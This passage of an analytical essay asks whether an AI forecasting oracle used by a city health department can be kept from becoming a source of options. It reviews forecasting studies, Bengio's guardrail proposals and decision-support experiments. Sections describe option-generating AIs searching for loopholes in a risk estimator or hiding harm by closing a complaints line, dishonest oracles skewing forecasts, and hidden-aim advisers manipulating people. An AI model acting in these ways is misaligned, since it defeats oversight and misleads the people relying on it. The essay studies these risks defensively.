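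The ranking itself would be less reliable if the oracle exaggerated the effects of some kinds of option more than others. Li and Ji found that the size of the errors varied between types of intervention. The city's list mixes messages, money and nurses, so an oracle that forecast double the true effect for the text messages, but not for the nurses, could put them in the wrong order. This is less likely when the options are all of one kind, such as 22 versions of a text message.

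For the same reason, a high correlation across many studies can be misleading. Suppose 80% of the variation in effects is between problems, because some outcomes are easier to change than others, and 20% is between the options for one problem. A forecaster that knew the average effect for each problem, but nothing about the options, would have an overall correlation of 0.89 and still could not rank the options in any one list. The correlation of 0.74 implied by Vivalt's results covers many unrelated subjects, so the figure for a single list could be much lower.

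*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measured this problem in medicine by hiding the treatment from the forecaster, using 878 comparisons between groups of patients in 655 trials. When Claude Sonnet 5 was given the registered plan, its squared error was 57% lower than that of a constant forecast. With every description of the treatment removed, its error was still 46% lower than the constant forecast's. A statistical model trained on earlier trials did better when it was not given the treatment.

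Sonnet's forecast changed sign in 86% of comparisons when Koyun swapped the two groups' treatments, so it did use the information about the treatment. Even when the treatments were hidden, a model could guess the type of drug from the rest of the plan 45% of the time, so the gap between 46% and 57% understates Sonnet's knowledge of treatments. But some of the results may have been in Sonnet's training data. Koyun could rule this out only for an older model, Llama 3.1, on 217 comparisons. In those, including the treatment reduced the error by about 1%, plus or minus about 11 points.

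An oracle that can rank options can also rank harmful ones. Bickley describes how Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model might refuse to write such posts but still tell someone which of their own would do the most damage. Limiting an oracle to evaluating options does not prevent this, because the user supplies them.

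### Options that researchers rarely test

Researchers usually register trials of ideas they already think are worth testing, so these tests include few proposals that an expert would reject at once. In Vivalt's sample, few of the reported effects were harmful, and the models forecast few harmful ones. A model that was bad at foreseeing harm could still have scored well. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an oracle would catch the one proposal in 1,000 that does serious damage, and missing that proposal would harm the city most.

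The tests also over-represent results that researchers can measure soon. An economist can count vaccinations in January, but would need several winters to find out whether vouchers lead residents to expect payment. Even for outcomes that the plans described, Vivalt's final sample included only about a tenth of the original questions.

Large-scale options are another gap in these tests. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used randomised designs, which usually leave some people untreated for comparison. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. A trial of weekend clinics in three pharmacies might go well, but opening them all over the city could leave hospitals short of nurses. Booking every adult an appointment would be a large and unusual intervention, so an oracle's accuracy on ordinary trials is weak evidence that its forecast of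 55% is right.

Success at predicting world events does not show that an AI can predict the effects of interventions. Someone can predict next winter's vaccination rate well from past rates without knowing how much a voucher would raise it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models' predictions of world events with those of people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024.

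The models' forecasts could not influence any decision in these tests, so the tests measure forecasting ability without the incentives to misreport that come with a real choice. The results are also averages over all the forecasts, while the city would act on the most favourable one.

A more relevant test would use past trials that compared several ways to raise vaccination, with results the oracle had not seen. The city could check how often the oracle's first choice was among the best, and how much coverage it would have lost by following the oracle. For new proposals, Li and Ji recommend using simulated rankings only to decide what to test on people. So the department could try the voucher and the nurses in different districts for one winter before paying for either across the whole city.

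## Whether a forecaster can be kept from becoming a source of options

Forecasts good enough to choose between the voucher and the nurses are also good enough to help someone design a better voucher. A forecaster meant only to judge options can end up helping to write them in four ways. Three of these require only that a department read the forecasts and react sensibly.

### Asking again with a revised option

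Suppose the department asks about five versions of the doctor's letter, keeps the one with the best forecast, writes five variants of it and asks again. After ten rounds it has asked about fifty letters. Nobody has asked the oracle for an idea, but its forecasts have shaped the final letter through ten rounds of selection.

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much this adds. Suppose the true effects of the changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of coverage, and r is 0.7. Each round then gains 0.81 points on average, and the gains add up because each round starts from the previous round's winner. The table shows the same fifty letters divided into different numbers of rounds.

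| Rounds | Variants per round | Most selection possible | Average gain in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.6 bits | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 25 | 9.3 bits | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 10 | 16.6 bits | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 5 | 23.2 bits | 8.1 points |

A real letter would improve less, because most changes to a decent letter probably make it worse and the department would run out of good changes. If the average change lowers the score by half a point, the letter gains 3.1 points in ten rounds and 1.1 in a single round.

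Side effects add up in the same way. Suppose the forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with how much pushier a change makes the letter. Choosing once from fifty variants then makes the letter pushier by about 0.7 standard deviations of a single change, while ten rounds of choosing from five variants make it pushier by 3.5. By then the letter might hint that patients who skip the shot will lose their place at the practice, which nobody in the department would have accepted in one step.

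Staff write and read all fifty letters, which is a real check. But they compare each draft only with the previous one, so they should also compare the last draft with the first.

### Options with details missing

An oracle has to make assumptions about opening hours and staffing to forecast the result of "weekend clinics in pharmacies". Suppose it forecasts 45% and notes that this assumes late opening and no appointments. If the department then adopts both, the oracle has designed part of the programme. In the extreme case, someone could submit "run whichever campaign gets 55% of adults vaccinated" and ask what it would cost. Because this option only states a goal, the oracle would have to work out a plan before it could estimate the cost.

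Careful writing can prevent most of this. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models each carry out the same 66 machine-learning ideas from written descriptions. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs were identical. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that didn't specify, for example, which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. But each idea was supposed to describe one specific change that another engineer could make from the text alone, and few proposals from a city department are that exact.

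### Forecasts that name the obstacle

Suppose the oracle forecasts 43% for the doctor's letter and adds that many people who read the letter want the shot but give up when they have to phone for an appointment. Almost anyone would then think of booking the appointments for them. The department would have found the 55% option missing from its list without the oracle proposing it.

In this case the leak helps the city, but it also gives the oracle influence. Most options have several obstacles, and the one that appears in the oracle's answer affects which solution people think of. If the answer had instead cited residents' distrust of the letter, the department might have spent the winter redesigning the letterhead.

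An oracle that gives only numbers can also reveal an obstacle, but more slowly. The staff would first have to think of adding a link for booking online to the letter. If the forecast then rose from 43% to 47%, they could guess that phoning is the problem.

### Programs that write the options

The remaining way for a forecaster to become a source of options is Tallinn's "master" program, which submits actions to a predictor and keeps the best. AI researchers have a strong reason to build it. A machine can write a research idea in seconds, but testing one can take days of computing, so using a good predictor to choose which ideas to test saves a lot of money.

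In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which of two ideas for the same goal will do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and gave it a tool for finding related work. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training.

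They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people voting on each. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%) and the majority vote on 22 (48.9%), a lead of only seven pairs. The best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, reached 60%.

Published ideas are an easier test in one way, because papers mostly report methods that worked. So Wen and colleagues also tested 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas. The ideas came from an earlier study, and an AI system had written about half of them. Their forecasting system got 21 comparisons right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

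They propose using the system as a reward model for programs that generate ideas, to choose among the ideas or to train the generator. In their robustness tests, they checked 289 features that might mislead the system, such as heavy use of mathematics. The system was right 81% of the time on average when the better idea had more of the feature, and 69% when the worse idea had more of it. It also tended somewhat to favour complex and specialised ideas. This does little harm while people write ideas for their own reasons, but a generator trained to score well could learn to write such ideas whether or not they work.

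Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models to do the same job, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Their best model was right 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5, without special training, was right 61.1% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, another version reached 67.5%. The lead over GPT-5 nearly vanished on pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, where the best small model scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. (Scores can fall below half because an answer counted only if it stayed right when the two ideas swapped places.)

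Some of these models also explained their choices, which lowered their accuracy to about 71%. One version often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Someone who used such an explanation to decide what to fix would be working on the wrong thing.

Mule and colleagues suggest using their models as reward models for AI agents but haven't tested this. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) connected a predictor to an agent that writes and runs its own experiments. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the predictor only read the plans, code and earlier results, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a similar system, ForeAgent, which predicts which solutions will work and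 then verifies them. Connecting a forecaster to a source of options is now ordinary engineering, though the gains so far are modest.

### How well models forecast machine-written ideas

How far such a loop can get depends partly on the forecasts. Bansal and colleagues had three AI models propose changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, then had five models forecast the new scores. Removing failed runs left 269 ideas. In the table, R² is the share of variation that forecasts and results have in common, so its square root is the r in the selection formula. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the score changes on each task, and the final one is calculated from the paper's figures.

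| Model | R² | Right about direction | Average forecast when the true change was +2 | Average true change when the forecast was +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | +0.4 | +0.6 |

All five models understated the large changes. Yet when Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of one standard deviation, the true improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. Both happen because forecasts and results agree only partly, so cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. A program that keeps the idea with the highest forecast will therefore still tend to get less improvement than forecast, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

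Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for changes to a program that detects toxic comments and 0.39 for one that recognises dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Someone who used a predictor on a new problem wouldn't know in advance how accurate it would be.

A model that both writes and judges options might overrate its own. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of this. The models' forecasts for their own ideas were 0.01 standard deviations more favourable than the other models' forecasts for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). But machines had written every idea, so the test couldn't detect a preference for machine ideas over human ones. Models did show that preference in Epoch AI's tests, although those tests covered finished work, not forecasts of a score.

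### Scientist AI and its guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a detailed plan for a forecaster that has no goals of its own. One part of the system would produce theories that could explain the data and weigh them by plausibility. The other part would use those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. The system would take it as a fact that someone wrote that flu shots are dangerous, but it would have to work out whether they are. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

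*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a strict training rule called consequence invariance. Nothing in training may reward the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts proved after people acted on them, but they may add those results to the data for a later model. A city would undermine the rule if it renewed forecasting contracts based on the accuracy of past forecasts it had acted on.

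One of the main uses Bengio and colleagues foresee for the predictor is as a guardrail for another AI. The other AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it would cause a specified harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor still only judges options, but another AI generates them instead of people. In the city, staff would only name the harms and set the limit.

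For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper also proposes training a separate program to generate experiments, since nobody can list every possible one. The program would favour experiments likely to be the most informative, according to the predictor's forecasts. The plan for a forecaster without goals therefore includes a way to turn it into a source of options. They warn that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into its next question would make it an agent, and that asking it for plans could bring back some of the dangers they want to avoid.

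### A cautious bound on harm

A guardrail fails if its estimate of harm is too low. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how to estimate harm from several theories when one is right but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates could give too low a figure even when the correct theory predicts harm. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but with enough theories, at least one will always predict disaster. The paper's compromise is to use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

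Suppose the city worries that sending nurses to workplaces will leave a clinic unable to treat urgent cases. The oracle has four theories (the figures are invented):

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics have nurses to spare | 60% | 1% |
| The remaining nurses will work overtime | 25% | 2% |
| A bad flu season will fill the clinics | 10% | 20% |
| Many nurses will be ill at once | 5% | 70% |

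The average estimate, weighted by plausibility, is 6.6%. To get the cautious figure, the oracle goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.1, it keeps the flu-season theory, because 10 is more than a tenth of 95, and drops the last theory, because 5 is less than a tenth of 100. The cautious figure is the highest remaining estimate, 20%. A city that accepts at most a 10% chance of harm would approve the visits if it used the average and reject them if it used the cautious figure.

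The guarantee depends on α. Let δ be the chance of failure that the city will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the probability the oracle gave the true theory before seeing any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious figure never falls below the true chance of harm. If the true theory started at 20% and the city accepts a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.01. That keeps all four theories, and the cautious figure rises to 70%. If the oracle initially gave the true theory no weight, there is no guarantee.

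Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where a program repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. Too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the run. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking nearly everything, so the program earned little. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the plain average. The bound offers a guarantee, but in this test the settings that were clearly more cautious than the average were barely usable.

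### When the author of the options is not human

In theory, it doesn't matter who writes the options, because the guarantee covers every possible action. But the guarantee assumes that the oracle calculates all the plausibilities exactly, and a real system would have to approximate them with a neural network, which makes mistakes. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio writes that it is an open problem how to ensure that the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

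People rarely search for such loopholes. A nurse proposes workplace visits because she thinks they will work, and she doesn't know where the estimator is wrong. Suppose the estimator wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 100. If the department writes a single harmful proposal, that proposal has a 1% chance of passing. A program that keeps rewriting a harmful proposal until one version passes has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500, if each attempt is independent. A program that learned from its rejections would need fewer attempts.

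A machine might also propose something that hides the harm. If the city learns about harm from a complaints line, closing the line makes the record look better. While the line works, the theory that people are being harmed and the theory that people are recording harm fit the data equally well, so more data cannot show which one the guardrail should use. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. The guardrail could then block the closure, provided that tampering with the record is a harm under one of the theories.

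Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper also advises blocking questions that assume something almost impossible, because a predictor's answers to such questions become arbitrary and a capable AI could exploit those answers. But they say more research is needed to find out whether a guardrail can guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

### Limits on the questions

The simplest defence is to limit how often the department may ask. The limit should cover the number of rounds as well as the number of options, since fifty letters gained 1.6 points in one round but 8.1 when spread over ten. Two rounds seem a reasonable compromise for an ordinary decision, because they let the staff fix an obvious mistake. A limit also prevents real improvements, like those lawmakers make when they revise a bill after seeing an official estimate.

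Repeated questions also weaken a guardrail that checks each answer separately because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many answers that are each acceptable alone could add up to a larger risk. For instance, a guardrail might release any answer that raises the odds of harm by no more than 10%. If the increases compound, fifty answers can multiply the odds by 117, which raises a risk of 0.1% to about 10%. One remedy they mention is to set a total risk budget for the series and divide it among the answers.

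Limits of this kind work best on people who intend to follow them. Others could split one decision into several, or train a model on saved forecasts to imitate the oracle with less computing, then query it as often as they liked. Bengio and colleagues' experiment generator relies on a similar shortcut. It would use a quick estimator trained on examples from the predictor, because running the predictor each time would take too much computing.

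A fixed format helps with vague options and with forecasts that mention an obstacle. The city could require each proposal to state who does what, where, when and with how many staff, and submit it only when all of these are filled in. The oracle would answer only with numbers. This would probably suit the city best, though it has a drawback too, since the department would never have read the remark about phoning for an appointment. The form should also leave room for detail, because longer plans tended to get better forecasts in Vivalt's tests. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the three strongest models forecast less accurately when they were given only the idea and not the code that implemented it.

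The department could also finish its whole list before anyone sees a forecast. Within a single decision, this stops staff from revising their options or borrowing solutions from the forecasts. It works less well for a campaign that the city repeats every winter, because the staff will remember last year's forecasts. It also doesn't keep out options that a machine wrote in advance, whether a script generated them or an analyst typed in a chatbot's ideas. For that, the department would need a low limit on the number of options and a named person who can explain each one.

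All these defences are rules about how people use the oracle. Better training cannot replace them, because making a forecaster perfectly honest doesn't make it any less useful to a program that writes options. The 2026 paper says that its guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

### Why an honest oracle may still be safer inside a loop

A program that queries an honest oracle in a loop is not necessarily as dangerous as an AI agent with the same abilities. An agent selects its outputs for their effects, so if people plan to block one route to its goal, it has a reason to choose another. An honest oracle gives the same forecast for the voucher whether the department intends to adopt the voucher, reject it or pass the forecast to a script. All the searching happens in the program around the oracle, and people can read that program's code, count its questions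 and switch it off. Bengio and colleagues deliberately put the goals in that outer program.

A dishonest oracle can make a harmful choice much more likely. Suppose one option in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful options get neither better nor worse honest forecasts than others. If a script submits 10,000 options to an honest oracle and takes the one with the best forecast, the chance that it is harmful is 0.1%, the same as for an option picked at random. An oracle that skewed its forecasts to cause harm would have about ten harmful options to choose from and could almost always get one of them chosen. With fifty options, the risk would be 0.1% with the honest oracle and 4.9% with the dishonest one.

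Bengio and colleagues formalize this argument. To help bring about a serious harm that takes many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They argue that very few of the possible predictors at any given level of accuracy would do this, and that nothing in training would select for them. By their theorem, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number for a real system, so the theorem mainly shows which two quantities would have to be small.

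The system doesn't exist in full yet. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for sorting the training data into facts and claims but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models, which learned by imitating people, as guardrails.

The argument assumes that an option's harm is unrelated to its forecast. I find it convincing when that is true, but often it isn't. A pushier letter may get a higher coverage forecast because pushing people works. An honest oracle would report this correctly, and a script that selected only for coverage would choose the pushiest letter it could find. The oracle would also forecast complaints if the script were written to request those forecasts.

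## Experiments on how people choose when shown forecasts instead of recommendations

The value of an oracle depends partly on how people use its forecasts. The calculations in the earlier sections model the city as a rule that turns forecasts into a choice, but people in a real department argue about the figures and sometimes ignore them.

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on decision support, where the usual system recommends one answer and explains it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person decides which possibilities to examine and the machine gives the evidence for and against each one.

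Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the reasons for and against it. She will do the same for any alternative you name, but she never tells you which to choose. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

In the city, Bluster would recommend the grocery voucher and list its advantages. A staff member who preferred the workplace nurses would be told why the voucher was better but get little help assessing the nurses. Miller argues that a recommendation focuses people on one option, which they then accept without checking or reject because they distrust the machine. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions settled on an explanation early and then looked for evidence against it.

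He expected evaluative AI to take more effort, and to be less popular in use than it was in his survey. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, and a yearly vaccination campaign fits that description fairly well.

An evaluation-only oracle resembles Prudence, except that it forecasts results instead of giving evidence. A forecast can still work like a recommendation. If the table shows only vaccination rates, anyone who wants a high rate can see from the 48% beside the voucher that it is the option to choose. Miller sees a similar risk in showing people a probability for every possibility, because they may fixate on the most likely one. The risk is probably smaller when the table has several outcomes and no option is best on all of them.

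### When the machine supplies the possibilities

Miller's framework allows a program to supply some of the possibilities people consider. His example is a program for diagnosing skin cancer that starts from seven possible diagnoses and highlights three likely ones for the doctor to explore. He also suggests that a machine could propose options people hadn't considered.

Later versions, with Miller as a co-author, give the machine more of this work. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that suggests diagnoses and updates them when a dermatologist corrects what it has detected in the image. The dermatologist can also add or remove diagnoses. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested it with dermatologists. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that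 the system rank all the possibilities. Yin and colleagues don't regard the ranking as a final decision, but a busy doctor could easily treat the top entry as a recommendation.

Shortening a standard list of seven diagnoses is a modest step, but the city has no standard list of vaccination campaigns, so a machine that suggested campaigns would be writing the options.

### Evidence without a recommended answer

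In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. An AI model also made a prediction for each house, and the researchers chose the houses so that half the predictions were wrong. Everyone saw basic facts about each house and one of three kinds of help. The Brier score in the last column penalises confident wrong answers, so lower is better.

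| Help from the AI | Agreed with it when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prediction, with the evidence for that prediction | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

Hiding the prediction made people much less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Adding evidence about the other two prices hardly changed how often they repeated those mistakes, but it made them less likely to reject correct predictions and led to the best overall score. All three groups took about 18 minutes, so the extra evidence didn't slow people down.

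The comparison between the last two groups comes close to testing what happens when people get the same information about every option. But people who saw evidence for a hidden prediction didn't know which price it supported, so the evidence would have been hard to use in any case.

Testing with an AI that is wrong half the time also gives an advantage to any design that makes people less likely to follow the AI. People shown evidence about all three prices agreed with the AI less often than people shown its recommendation, by 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and 7 points when it was right. If those rates stayed the same, the recommendation would produce more right answers whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price may pick another wrong one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found in *Beyond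 Recommender* (2024) that the best role for an AI depended on its accuracy. An AI that analysed the options could be preferable to one that recommended an answer, especially when the AI performed poorly.

People can also follow misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. An oracle that misreported its forecasts could mislead careful readers in the same way.

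A recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present.

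A shift of the size Benk and Miller measured would lead someone who otherwise accepts 10% of the false themes to accept about 14%. Adding an explanation to the recommendation would raise this to about 17%. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much. In the city, a recommendation might similarly lead officials to approve more schemes that don't work and reject fewer that do.

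People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those with no help. But their estimated shift was in the same direction as the shift with a plain recommendation and about half as large, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real effect. They also took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

### Pilots choosing where to land

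House prices and word puzzles have right answers that already exist, while the city has to choose an action. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of choice with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport when a flight could not continue as planned.

All the pilots had the same table of facts about every nearby airport, such as weather, runway conditions and the fuel left on arrival. One group had only this table. Another also got up to three recommended airports, with possible problems marked in yellow or red. For a third group, the system marked problems throughout the flight but recommended nothing. The last group got both the continuous warnings and the recommendations.

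In one test, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover but did not account for the other flights that would be diverted there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table.

| Help from the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous warnings | 4 of 8 |
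| Continuous warnings and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Because the groups were so small, only the difference between the pilots given recommendations and those given the plain table was statistically significant. Three of the pilots given recommendations set them aside and worked through the airports themselves. Only two pilots in that group thought of the traffic, and both were among those three.

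No version of the table included traffic, just as the city's first table left out what residents would expect next year. Most pilots who saw the plain table still avoided Hanover, usually because of the traffic. The recommendation seems to have made pilots less likely to consider factors missing from the table, which is a serious problem if nobody listed the most important outcome.

Recommendations did not save time compared with warnings alone. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of AI help decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both warnings and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was less certain. Many pilots with both had already used the warnings to plan for an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

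### Feedback on people's own plans

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants for choosing investments. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked people to write down their plan and their reasons, then commented on risks and gaps, generally without naming a fund to buy. Most of the 21 participants had invested in such funds before. Each used both assistants, in random order, on a simulated trading site with 31 funds.

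| Average result | Comments on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mental workload score | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

The comments led to slightly better diversification across countries, but the recommendations led to slightly better diversification across industries. Results varied so much between people that these differences could easily be due to chance, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests. The gap between confidence and later satisfaction is more striking, but satisfaction partly depended on prices the researchers invented. People spent nearly all the extra time writing the plan.

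The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts or recommendations better help people find options they would have missed. People examined more funds when they had to write their own plan, but more of them said the recommendations gave them new ideas. Neither assistant could reveal an unlisted option, because all 31 funds were on the screen. Participants had already opened about 29 of them in an earlier round.

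People who already had a detailed plan gained less from the comments, and some admitted afterwards that they had been too attached to their plan to listen. This is a drawback of having the department finish its list before anyone sees a forecast, because staff have more time to become attached to their favourites. It might help to have one group write the options and another choose among them.

Eleven participants preferred the assistant that gave recommendations and 10 preferred the one that gave comments, so some people evidently want to do the thinking themselves even when it takes twice as long.

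### Seeing the forecast after deciding

Another way to keep people thinking is to delay the forecast. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system with nine infants. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each estimate only after deciding on further treatment.

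When the system estimated a 1% risk of cerebral palsy for an infant who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate. The developers, who had expected questions about how the model worked, added a graph with a separate estimate for each five-second window. For the next infant, the system gave an overall risk of 8%, with higher estimates near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

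The eighth infant was the most informative case. The clinicians judged the infant's risk to be low, but the system estimated it at 76%. One clinician said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

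The forecast led the clinicians to look again but didn't replace their judgement. The study had only nine infants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the forecast improved their decisions. Its forecasts were also about a patient, while the city's would compare possible actions. The department could still copy the procedure by having each member of staff rank the proposals before seeing any forecasts, then look more closely wherever the forecasts didn't support their ranking. Breaking a forecast down by district or age group might help staff check it, as the five-second windows helped the clinicians.

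Delay is less practical in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared three kinds of support for urgent medical decisions: no AI, information compiled by an AI, and the same kind of information with recommendations. Participants rated both kinds of AI help as more effective than none. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, but that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

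### Advisers with a hidden aim

In all these experiments, the AI was at worst mistaken. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers designed to get people to choose badly. They randomly assigned 233 people to talk to a neutral AI adviser or to one of two advisers with a hidden aim. Each person faced three imaginary situations, involving either purchases or emotional problems. Every situation had four fixed options, one best and three harmful. People rated the options before and after the conversation.

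In the purchasing situations, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with a hidden-aim adviser and about 30% with the neutral one. (The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral adviser.) In the emotional situations, the figures were about 42% and 13%. People moved to the best purchase in nearly a third of cases with the neutral adviser and about 5% with the others.

Two of the advisers had a hidden aim, and one of these also had instructions based on research into persuasion. Both shifted people's choices by about the same amount. A developer who checked an oracle only for known persuasion methods might therefore fail to notice that it was steering people's choices.

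In the purchasing situations, 79% to 87% of people rated the advisers with hidden aims as helpful, and only 13% to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. So if the city asked its staff whether they found the oracle useful, it would learn little about whether the oracle was steering them.

The experiment shows that fixing the options does not by itself prevent steering, but it probably overstates the danger for the city. The participants were members of the public making short, imaginary decisions alone, with nothing at stake. The advisers had been instructed to influence them, and could hold a conversation and make false statements. An evaluation-only oracle would give a few numbers to a department with time to discuss them. The researchers also put three harmful options on every list, while a department can screen its own options.

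People might also behave differently if they knew the adviser could be hostile. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (James Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from a much stronger program. The program would be set up to help the player either win or lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested move, which would show whether the advice had any influence.

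They point out that someone who knows nothing should sometimes follow an adviser that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of five doors, following the adviser's suggestion beats guessing whenever the adviser is more than 20% likely to be friendly. The threshold would be higher for the city. If the five forecasts in its original table were the true results, a random choice would average 45.2% coverage. A friendly oracle would lead staff to choose the voucher, for 48%, and a hostile one would lead them to choose the doctor's letter, for 43%. Following the oracle would therefore beat a random choice only if it was more than 44% likely to be friendly. Staff who could choose better than at random would need still more confidence in it.

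### Steering with true information

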